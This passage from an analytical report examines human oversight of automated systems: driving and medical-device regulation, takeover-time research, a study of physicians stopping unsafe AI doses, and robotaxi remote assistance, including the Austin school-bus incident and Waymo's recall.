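Investigators will also need good records. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in May 2026 would require vehicles to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the whole Uber crash in Tempe, from first detection to impact. Another late proposal would require manufacturers to identify the limitations of each simulation tool and describe how a feature responds to failures, whether by using backup equipment or by withdrawing the automated function.

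The rules assign duties to a person only when the vehicle's design depends on one. A "fallback user" must be ready to take over when the system asks, so the manufacturer has to show that the car and the user interact safely. Under the May proposal, for example, attention depends on whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that a vehicle can also operate without a fallback user. The system must then handle its own failures, and the people on board are only passengers. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the Forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

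The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, because regulators have agreed on the kinds of evidence a manufacturer must produce but will still have to judge whether each company's evidence is good enough.

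### Britain's careful and competent driver

A law that accepts proof of safety instead of requiring a human driver must specify how safe the vehicle has to be. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

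The Act takes almost the opposite approach to monitoring from Article 14. It counts a vehicle as traveling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A car that is safe only when a driver is monitoring it therefore can't qualify as self-driving. Someone may still have to take over after a warning, but the car has to drive safely in the meantime and remain safe if they don't respond.

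The British standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to meet than one based on the average driver. Suppose that people in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk, tired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles and 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then have 4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.7 crashes per million miles. An automated car with 3.2 crashes per million miles would be 20% safer than the average driver, so a rule based on the average would allow it on the road. But it would be about 20% more dangerous than the careful driver, so it should not meet the British standard.

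Regulators can't reliably calculate careful drivers' crash rate without good mileage figures for them. Waymo's safety margin over the average driver is probably large enough to meet a careful-driver benchmark anyway, but a company with a smaller margin could dispute the benchmark for years.

Regulators can avoid this problem by defining the careful driver's behavior instead of her crash rate. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane on motorways, includes a model driver for cases such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then slows at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). At 60 km/h, she would travel 19 meters before braking and about 18 more before stopping, if the brakes reached full force at once. She would therefore stop in time for a stationary obstacle first visible 45 meters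 ahead, and an automated car that hit it would have done worse than the model. If the obstacle were first visible at 30 meters, the model driver would hit it too.

This gives testers a clear answer, but it is a better measure of competence than of care. The model takes the car's speed as given, so it couldn't be used to determine whether the Waymo in Santa Monica should already have been going more slowly.

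### Medical devices in the United States

Before a high-risk device goes on sale in the United States, the FDA looks for evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. If that use depends on a person, the manufacturer has to show that the person can perform that role. In 2023 the agency published guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment to control it. One example adjusts an anesthetic according to the patient's brain activity. The guidance recommends that manufacturers plan for failed sensors, define a fallback mode, and consider whether clinicians will trust the automation too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to take over.

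FDA guidance is only a recommendation, but some US device rules are binding and more specific than Article 14. Since 2019 a federal regulation has covered infusion pumps that take commands from separate dosing software. It requires the manufacturer to ensure that treatment stays safe if the connection drops, for example by having the pump return to a preprogrammed, safe rate of delivery. That fallback protects a sleeping wearer without anyone having to press a stop button.

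Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software isn't regulated as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA kept this distinction in guidance it finalized in January 2026 (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The exemption depends on whether the professional can check the advice, not on how often she does, so it assumes a high d for software that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

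In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public about generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), written by the law firm's medical device lawyers, warns that formal policy could take months or years.

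The FDA's discussion paper ranks each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, with four steps: giving information, directing someone toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Independently prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower on the harm scale than independently starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke treatment can kill. Advice on adjusting background insulin ranks high on that scale, even though the software only gives information.

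The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower a function's rank. Software for patients might rank higher than the same software for clinicians, since patients are less able to check it. Both ideas are sensible, and they go further than Article 14 because they take into account whether the person could realistically catch an error. But the scale ranks a supervised function as less risky than an unsupervised one, which is right only if the supervisor catches a useful share of the errors. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of ranks would require, or how the ranks relate to the existing classes of medical device.

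Some devices of this kind would plan and carry out several steps by themselves. For these, the paper suggests testing whether the software pauses for a human check before taking an irreversible action. Unlike constant monitoring, this directs the person's attention to the points where a mistake can't be undone.

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The argument has some force, though the firm's clients would also save money if they needed less evidence before launch. The drawback is that the first patients would bear more of the risk.

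Monitoring by sample, one of the options in the paper, is also poor at catching rare errors. Suppose software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, and independent clinicians review a random 1% of its outputs. After 100,000 uses, it will have made about ten such mistakes. The chance that the reviewers have seen any of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or roughly 10%. Reports of harm might reveal the problem sooner, but only after someone has been hurt.

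The FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. It also plans a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate robots with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked for changes to the draft, including narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

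### A person or proof

Article 14 allows a machine to be used only if a capable person oversees it. The UN rules and the British Act instead accept evidence about the machine, and give people a role only where the design needs one. Neither medicine nor road transport follows only one of these models. A car with driver assistance still depends on its driver, and UN Regulation No. 171 requires such a car to check that the driver stays engaged. European medical devices must pass a clinical evaluation whether or not someone oversees them, and Article 14 adds a requirement for human oversight.

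The two models fail in different ways. A hospital can meet an oversight requirement on paper by assigning a nurse to a machine that leaves her no time to react, and an inspector who reads her job description won't see the problem. A carmaker can present an otherwise excellent safety case that omits the conditions in which its cars will fail. The second failure is easier to detect, because crashes accumulate and a regulator can compare them with what the company predicted. In the hospital, investigators may record the nurse's mistake and never ask whether anyone could have reacted in time.

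The right model of human oversight depends more on the time available to intervene than on the industry. A surgeon watching a slow bone cutter can do most of what paragraph 4 describes, but nobody can do it during emergency braking. It is harder to say which model suits insulin dosing.

Suppose a company develops a learned insulin system that needs no meal announcements or other attention from its wearer. To sell it in the United States, the company would mainly need trials showing that the system is safe when used that way. In Europe it would also need clinical evidence, and from August 2028 it would have to show that people can oversee the system effectively. A regulator could read that as requiring alarms, a safe fallback dose and a clinic that reviews the records, since paragraph 3 lets oversight vary with autonomy and context. A stricter regulator could conclude that a system designed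 to need no attention isn't under effective oversight. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying the Act alongside medical device law by 1 August 2027, a year before the company would have to comply.

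## Can a person watching the system catch its errors in time?

Article 14 assumes that a competent, well-supported person can notice a machine's error and intervene before it hurts anyone. People do this fairly well when the error is obvious and they have minutes to think, but worse when it comes without warning or leaves them only seconds. They will probably do worse still as errors become rarer.

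### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained most of the problem in the context of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails, which people do badly.

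One reason a person may miss a system's errors is that attention fades. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had a job of this kind. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

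Operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Automation bias has a similar effect on people who receive advice from a system. A physician, for example, may read a recommendation carefully and still not look for evidence against it.

People also lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator makes a few smooth corrections, but one who is out of practice overcorrects, sets the process swinging, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. If robots do most of the bone cutting in surgery, a surgeon who has to finish by hand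 could also be out of practice.

Someone who hasn't been in control also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system could steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tire, and the driver would notice nothing until the system could no longer hold the lane.

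Companies often install automation because it does the job better than the operator, who must then judge whether it is doing the job correctly. Bainbridge called that task impossible where the computer makes decisions that are beyond human judgment. She thought supervision could still work when a failure takes minutes to become dangerous, because the operator might have time to work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

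### How long a takeover takes

Most experiments on taking over from automation concern driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. They measured the time from an alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 76 meters in that time.

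Drivers' average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, partly because people take longer when they aren't in a hurry. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. In the earlier example, where an obstacle comes into view 120 meters ahead on a dry road, the driver had 2.3 seconds to start braking hard. An average driver would barely start in time, and a slower one would hit the obstacle.

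Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from unusually slow drivers, who do not show up in an average. Drivers also need time after the takeover to brake or change lanes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and compared the warning times experimenters recommended with how long drivers took to respond. On average, the recommended warnings left six seconds after the takeover, more than twice the 2.65 seconds the takeover itself required. In one experiment, drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions down to a preset rate.

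The most common warning time in this research is seven seconds. If the maneuver takes four seconds, the driver has three to take over. In one experiment in the review, undistracted young drivers in light traffic took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over (standard deviation 0.97), while young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds (standard deviation 1.24). Takeover times are skewed toward slow responses, and if they follow a log-normal curve, about 27% of the first group and two-thirds of the second would take longer than three seconds. This calculation is rough because the four-second figure comes from a different experiment, but it shows that a seven-second warning can be too short for many drivers even when it is much longer than the average takeover time.

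### Touching the controls and regaining control

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, a review of 83 articles by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, lists separate measures for when drivers look at the road, put their hands on the wheel, first steer or brake, and begin their final evasive action. Researchers most often record a takeover when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way.

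Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose measuring takeover time until the driver consciously controls the car. They cite evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex. But studies of conscious control usually rely on the same two-degree and one-tenth thresholds, which can't distinguish deliberate steering from a startled jerk of the wheel.

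Drivers who take over quickly may still control the vehicle poorly. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis examined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping. Urgency probably explains part of this, because it makes people quicker and rougher.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied what makes each stage of a takeover fast or slow. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, it beeped and displayed a message. Each driver went through this nine times with varying traffic and task difficulty, which produced 466 usable takeovers.

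The researchers then tested which information best predicted the drivers' responses. Measures of situational awareness, such as alertness and how often the driver had been glancing at the road, reduced by 9% the error in predicting when drivers would press the takeover button. Spare capacity, a driver's ability minus the demands of the task, did not significantly improve that prediction. In predicting how long drivers took to consciously take control, spare capacity reduced the error by 12%, and adding awareness did not significantly reduce it further. So an alert driver may press the button promptly but still be slow to take conscious control if the situation demands more than she can handle.

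The evidence for spare capacity is weaker than it looks, because some of it came from questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover. Drivers may have rated the task as harder because they had just struggled with it.

### Failures without a warning

A car can warn its driver only about problems it detects. If its software doesn't recognize a pedestrian, the car keeps driving without a warning, which researchers call a silent failure. Drivers who use an assistance system have to be ready for one at all times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with an alert than without one, but those averages don't show how often drivers fail to respond at all.

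In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver assistance. Each drove a simulated city route on which the system failed six times. In one case a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and in another a parked car pulled out. Drivers had about ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision. They didn't take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed (about 15%), though all had practiced on a silent failure beforehand. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

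The true success rate may well have been lower than 85%. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered past a threshold, and the researchers counted this as a success without testing whether the car would have stopped. The average lead time, apparently the time left before the collision, was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 meters in that time and needs about 14 meters to stop under hard braking, so a driver who braked gently or a little later than average would have hit the pedestrian.

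Drivers in experiments also have more reason to expect a failure than drivers on the road do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which simulated a car that fails to avoid a motorcycle, participants were told that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. In Liang and Kästle's experiment, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after each session began, too soon for attention to fade as Bainbridge described. Expecting a failure shortens the response. In the 129 studies, people took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first.

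In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using assistance systems in 99 car models. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver wasn't simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 66% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they had started before the system switched off, so most weren't waiting for the car to hand over control.

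Taking over didn't end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This can happen even when the driver responds well, because a car that is closing a gap keeps closing it until the brakes take effect. A study that measures only up to the driver's first movement will therefore often miss the most dangerous moment.

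In these data, drivers also seem to notice when the car isn't driving as they would, which is somewhat encouraging for human oversight. Wang and Zhou modeled how drivers brake when they are in control, then applied the model to the moments before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead more aggressively than the model predicted a driver would.

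A collection of takeovers leaves out the errors that drivers missed, so researchers can't use it alone to estimate d, the share of the machine's errors that the overseer catches. They would also have to follow people for weeks or months to see whether drivers pay less attention as they come to trust the system. Wang and Zhou describe one long-term MIT study that recorded 122 participants over 511,000 miles, but it wasn't designed to study takeovers.

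### Physicians and unsafe doses

A person overseeing a system in intensive care has much more time to catch its errors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians had to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for simulated patients with sepsis. The researchers made up the AI's recommendations but told the physicians that the AI had done well on past patient data and had not yet been tested on new patients.

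Each physician saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. For each one, the physician examined the patient, chose doses for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the choice. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. That question makes the study relevant to closed-loop devices as well as to systems that only give advice. Of the six AI recommendations each physician saw, four were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

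The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses.

In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. This rarely worked, but two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe dose changed their minds and allowed it.

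A recommendation can still influence a physician who rejects it. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe advice was much further from their initial choice, so moving even a small fraction of the way toward it could change the dose considerably. A device that records only whether the physician pressed "stop" would not capture these dose changes.

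The researchers also tracked the physicians' eyes and got usable data from 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The physicians evidently noticed that something was wrong. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as which patient data had influenced the advice most, but nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

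The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and settled on a dose, so they could probably reject an extreme recommendation by comparing it with that dose. A clinician who sees the AI's recommendation first has no dose of her own to compare it with, so I expect her to catch fewer errors.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their use of extreme doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. The physicians also faced no time pressure, whereas a real intensive-care unit has many competing demands, so 83% is probably optimistic for everyday use. The 29% is harder to interpret because nobody knows the best dose for a particular sepsis patient, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. Some of those who stopped a safe dose may simply have preferred a different one.

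### When unsafe advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, far more than anyone would accept from a real product. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and that physicians stop the same proportions as before. Of the 100 unsafe doses, they stop 83 and let 17 through. Of the 9,900 safe doses, they stop 29%, or 2,871. The share of their interventions that are correct is

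83 ÷ (83 + 2,871) = 2.8%.

In the simulation itself, the same rates made about 59% of interventions correct. The physicians are just as skilled in the new example, but there are many more safe doses that they could wrongly stop.

Whether this oversight does more good than harm depends on what happens after the physician stops a safe dose. If she gives a different safe dose, the only harm is her lost time. But if more than 83 of the 2,871 unnecessary stops, or about one in 35, led to harm as serious as an unsafe dose would have caused, patients would be better off without the oversight.

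Physicians would be unlikely to keep intervening at this rate. Once they learn that 97 of every 100 interventions were unnecessary, they will start to accept recommendations they are unsure about. The standard model of detection in psychology can estimate how many unsafe recommendations they would still catch. It assumes that how dangerous recommendations seem to a physician follows one bell curve for safe recommendations and another, with a higher average, for unsafe ones. The physician stops any recommendation that seems more dangerous than some threshold. Stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones implies that the two curves are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If physicians raise their threshold until they stop only 2% of safe recommendations, the model predicts that they will catch just 29% of unsafe ones.

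| Per 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe | Unsafe doses stopped | Unsafe doses let through | Safe doses stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the simulation | 83 | 17 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| Physicians more reluctant to intervene | 29 | 71 | 198 | 13% |

The second row is a prediction from a simple model, and real physicians may do better. The physicians in that row let through four times as many dangerous doses, but they would seem more sensible to a hospital manager because they interrupt treatment far less often and are right more often when they do.

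This effect adds to the loss of attention that Bainbridge described. When a machine is more reliable, people have less reason to look for errors and are more hesitant to act on a suspicion. A value of d measured in an experiment where the machine often makes errors is therefore probably too high for a product that seldom makes one. This matters for anyone who tests oversight before approving a device.

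### What helps, and by how much

Better alerts bring some of the largest gains in how quickly drivers take over, but only for failures that the car detects. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner when an alert used sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies made this comparison. A car at 100 km/h travels 39 meters in that time.

Earlier warnings help too, but drivers respond to them more slowly. McDonald and colleagues estimate that each additional second of warning delays the takeover by about 0.27 seconds, which leaves about 0.73 seconds more for the maneuver. A car at 100 km/h would have to recognize a problem 240 meters ahead to give the driver the 2.65 seconds for the takeover and six seconds afterward that the review of 100 articles found. A driver who is warned too early may see nothing wrong and dismiss the warning as a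 false alarm.

Driver monitoring works by keeping people ready to act. Cameras can follow a driver's eyes, though poor lighting or a blocked view can prevent this. Liang, Calvert and van Lint consider visual attention a strong predictor of slow responses. In the takeover studies, holding a device such as a phone delayed takeovers by 1.33 seconds on average, and closed eyes delayed them by 1.19 seconds. A system that got the driver to put down the phone or wake up before anything went wrong might recover most of that time. It would do less for a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

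Extra information on the windshield has had mixed results. Wang, He and colleagues tested several displays, including one that put boxes around the objects the car had detected, so that drivers could notice when a pedestrian had no box. This display raised drivers' awareness scores, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over. But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on takeovers, and with only 12 drivers per display the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Displays that included the car's planned path also increased trust, which could be dangerous if drivers don't catch more of the car's failures.

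In medicine, a second opinion may be the most useful addition. In the intensive-care simulation, it could have cut the share of unsafe doses that got through from 17% to 8%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It would also take up a lot of senior colleagues' time. Physicians asked for senior help in 36% of trials with safe advice, so in the example above, stopping nine more unsafe doses would mean about 3,600 such requests. Not all of them would be due to the AI, since physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they had seen its advice.

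Practice can restore skill and expectation. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which shows that even one rehearsal helps. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, so the improvement doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't feasible. She advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

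Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and better design can make a problem worse, as automation can. Training also becomes harder to justify as machines improve. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. A hospital can require surgeons to practice for a failure that most of them will never see, and remote staff who supervise driverless cars can practice at work. Carmakers have no comparable way to make the millions of people who buy cars with driver assistance practice.

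## What happens when the overseer is far away?

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can take over, so it gets help from staff in offices that may be thousands of miles away. At US robotaxi companies, these staff mostly advise the car (remote assistance) rather than drive it (remote driving). Both kinds of help depend on a phone network and on a pool of staff that many cars share.

### How remote assistance works

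In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use remote staff. His office published their replies in one file, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a self-driving truck company. Most of the companies describe the same basic process. When the software can't interpret a situation clearly, it sends a request to a remote agent, often with a question or a proposed plan. The agent looks at the scene and answers, and the software determines whether it can safely follow the advice.

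At Waymo, each request from a car goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Some agents check whether a car is clean, and others suggest paths around obstacles. Answers take seconds on average, and Waymo states in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. The software can also reject an agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

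Remote agents who only respond to requests from the vehicle avoid the long, uneventful watch that wears down attention. But they see each scene without knowing what led up to it, and they can't correct errors that the software hasn't detected, so d, the share of errors that the overseer catches, is zero for those errors. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance isn't meant to prevent collisions in real time.

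Remote assistance works better when there is no hurry. After the Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

The kind of help cars need also changes as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now. If software takes over the routine cases first, a growing share of the cases that reach agents will be unfamiliar.

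### Driving from a distance

Tesla allows remote driving only when nothing else has freed a stuck car. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

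Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice, because the operator sees where the car was a moment ago and each command takes time to reach it. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car. At 10 mph, the car travels about 6 meters before it starts to brake. At 30 mph, it travels about 19 meters, so a low speed limit for remote driving makes sense.

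Tesla's cars have crashed under remote control at least twice, both times in Austin, Texas. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the crashes from federal records. In July 2025, a remote operator took over, sped up, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. Each had a safety monitor behind the wheel, but this second overseer didn't prevent the crash.

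Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because the company hasn't disclosed how often its operators take control.

### What the companies told Markey

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. In its report on the replies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticizes this secrecy and finds that practices vary widely:

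| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst-case delay (milliseconds) | Remote staff abroad | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | None | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | None | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given | None | No |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given | None | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | None | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | Not given | About half | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
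| Zoox | Not given | 333 | None | No |

Markey's office worries most about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who are farther from the cars and need only a Philippine driver's license. Waymo replied that these agents train on US road rules and that only US staff handle complex emergencies. The extra delay of 100 milliseconds probably matters little for advice, since the agent takes seconds to look and answer. It would matter more for remote driving, but Tesla, the only company that lets staff drive its cars remotely, gave no delay figures. The concern about road rules is more serious, because an agent who misunderstands a law where the car is driving can give the wrong answer however fast the connection is.

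Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its software resolves most of them itself, and that the figures are trade secrets. May Mobility said the numbers could mislead because companies don't measure these things in a standard way. They have a point, since a company whose cars ask for help more readily might be safer. But to judge whether remote staff prevent more harm than they cause, a regulator would need to know how often an answer changes what a car does, and how often that answer is wrong.

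Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. The audit examined training and procedures, which can be good even if agents sometimes make dangerous mistakes. Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

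Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced legislation that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for delays and for reporting.

### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, described in the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

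At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

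The Waymo car was obeying the law until a remote agent gave it incorrect information. In the earlier comparison, f was the chance of this kind of error, in which an overseer turns a harmless action into a harmful one. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against overseas staff. The safety board hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

The incident also shows a limit to the companies' assurance. Software can reject a path through a cyclist when its sensors detect the cyclist. But if it can't determine whether a bus's signals are on and refers the question to a person, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The software may therefore be least able to catch an overseer's mistakes in the situations where it depends on the overseer's help.

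Even if agents rarely give wrong answers, those answers could cause many violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Suppose the cars have 5,000 encounters a week and ask an agent for help in one of every ten, and agents wrongly clear the car to go in 1% of their answers. Wrong answers alone would then send five cars a week past stopped buses.

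If two agents had to agree before the car could move, and they made mistakes independently, this would happen only about once in 20 weeks. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture might well make the same mistake. Asking both would also take longer, but waiting a few more seconds behind a stopped bus does little harm.

### The recall and what came after

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over their behavior around school buses, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking it. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so these cars drove on.

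Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22 and identified the cause in October. It updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17, then filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. The fault appeared only with the August release, so Waymo could not have found it in the millions of miles it had driven before then.

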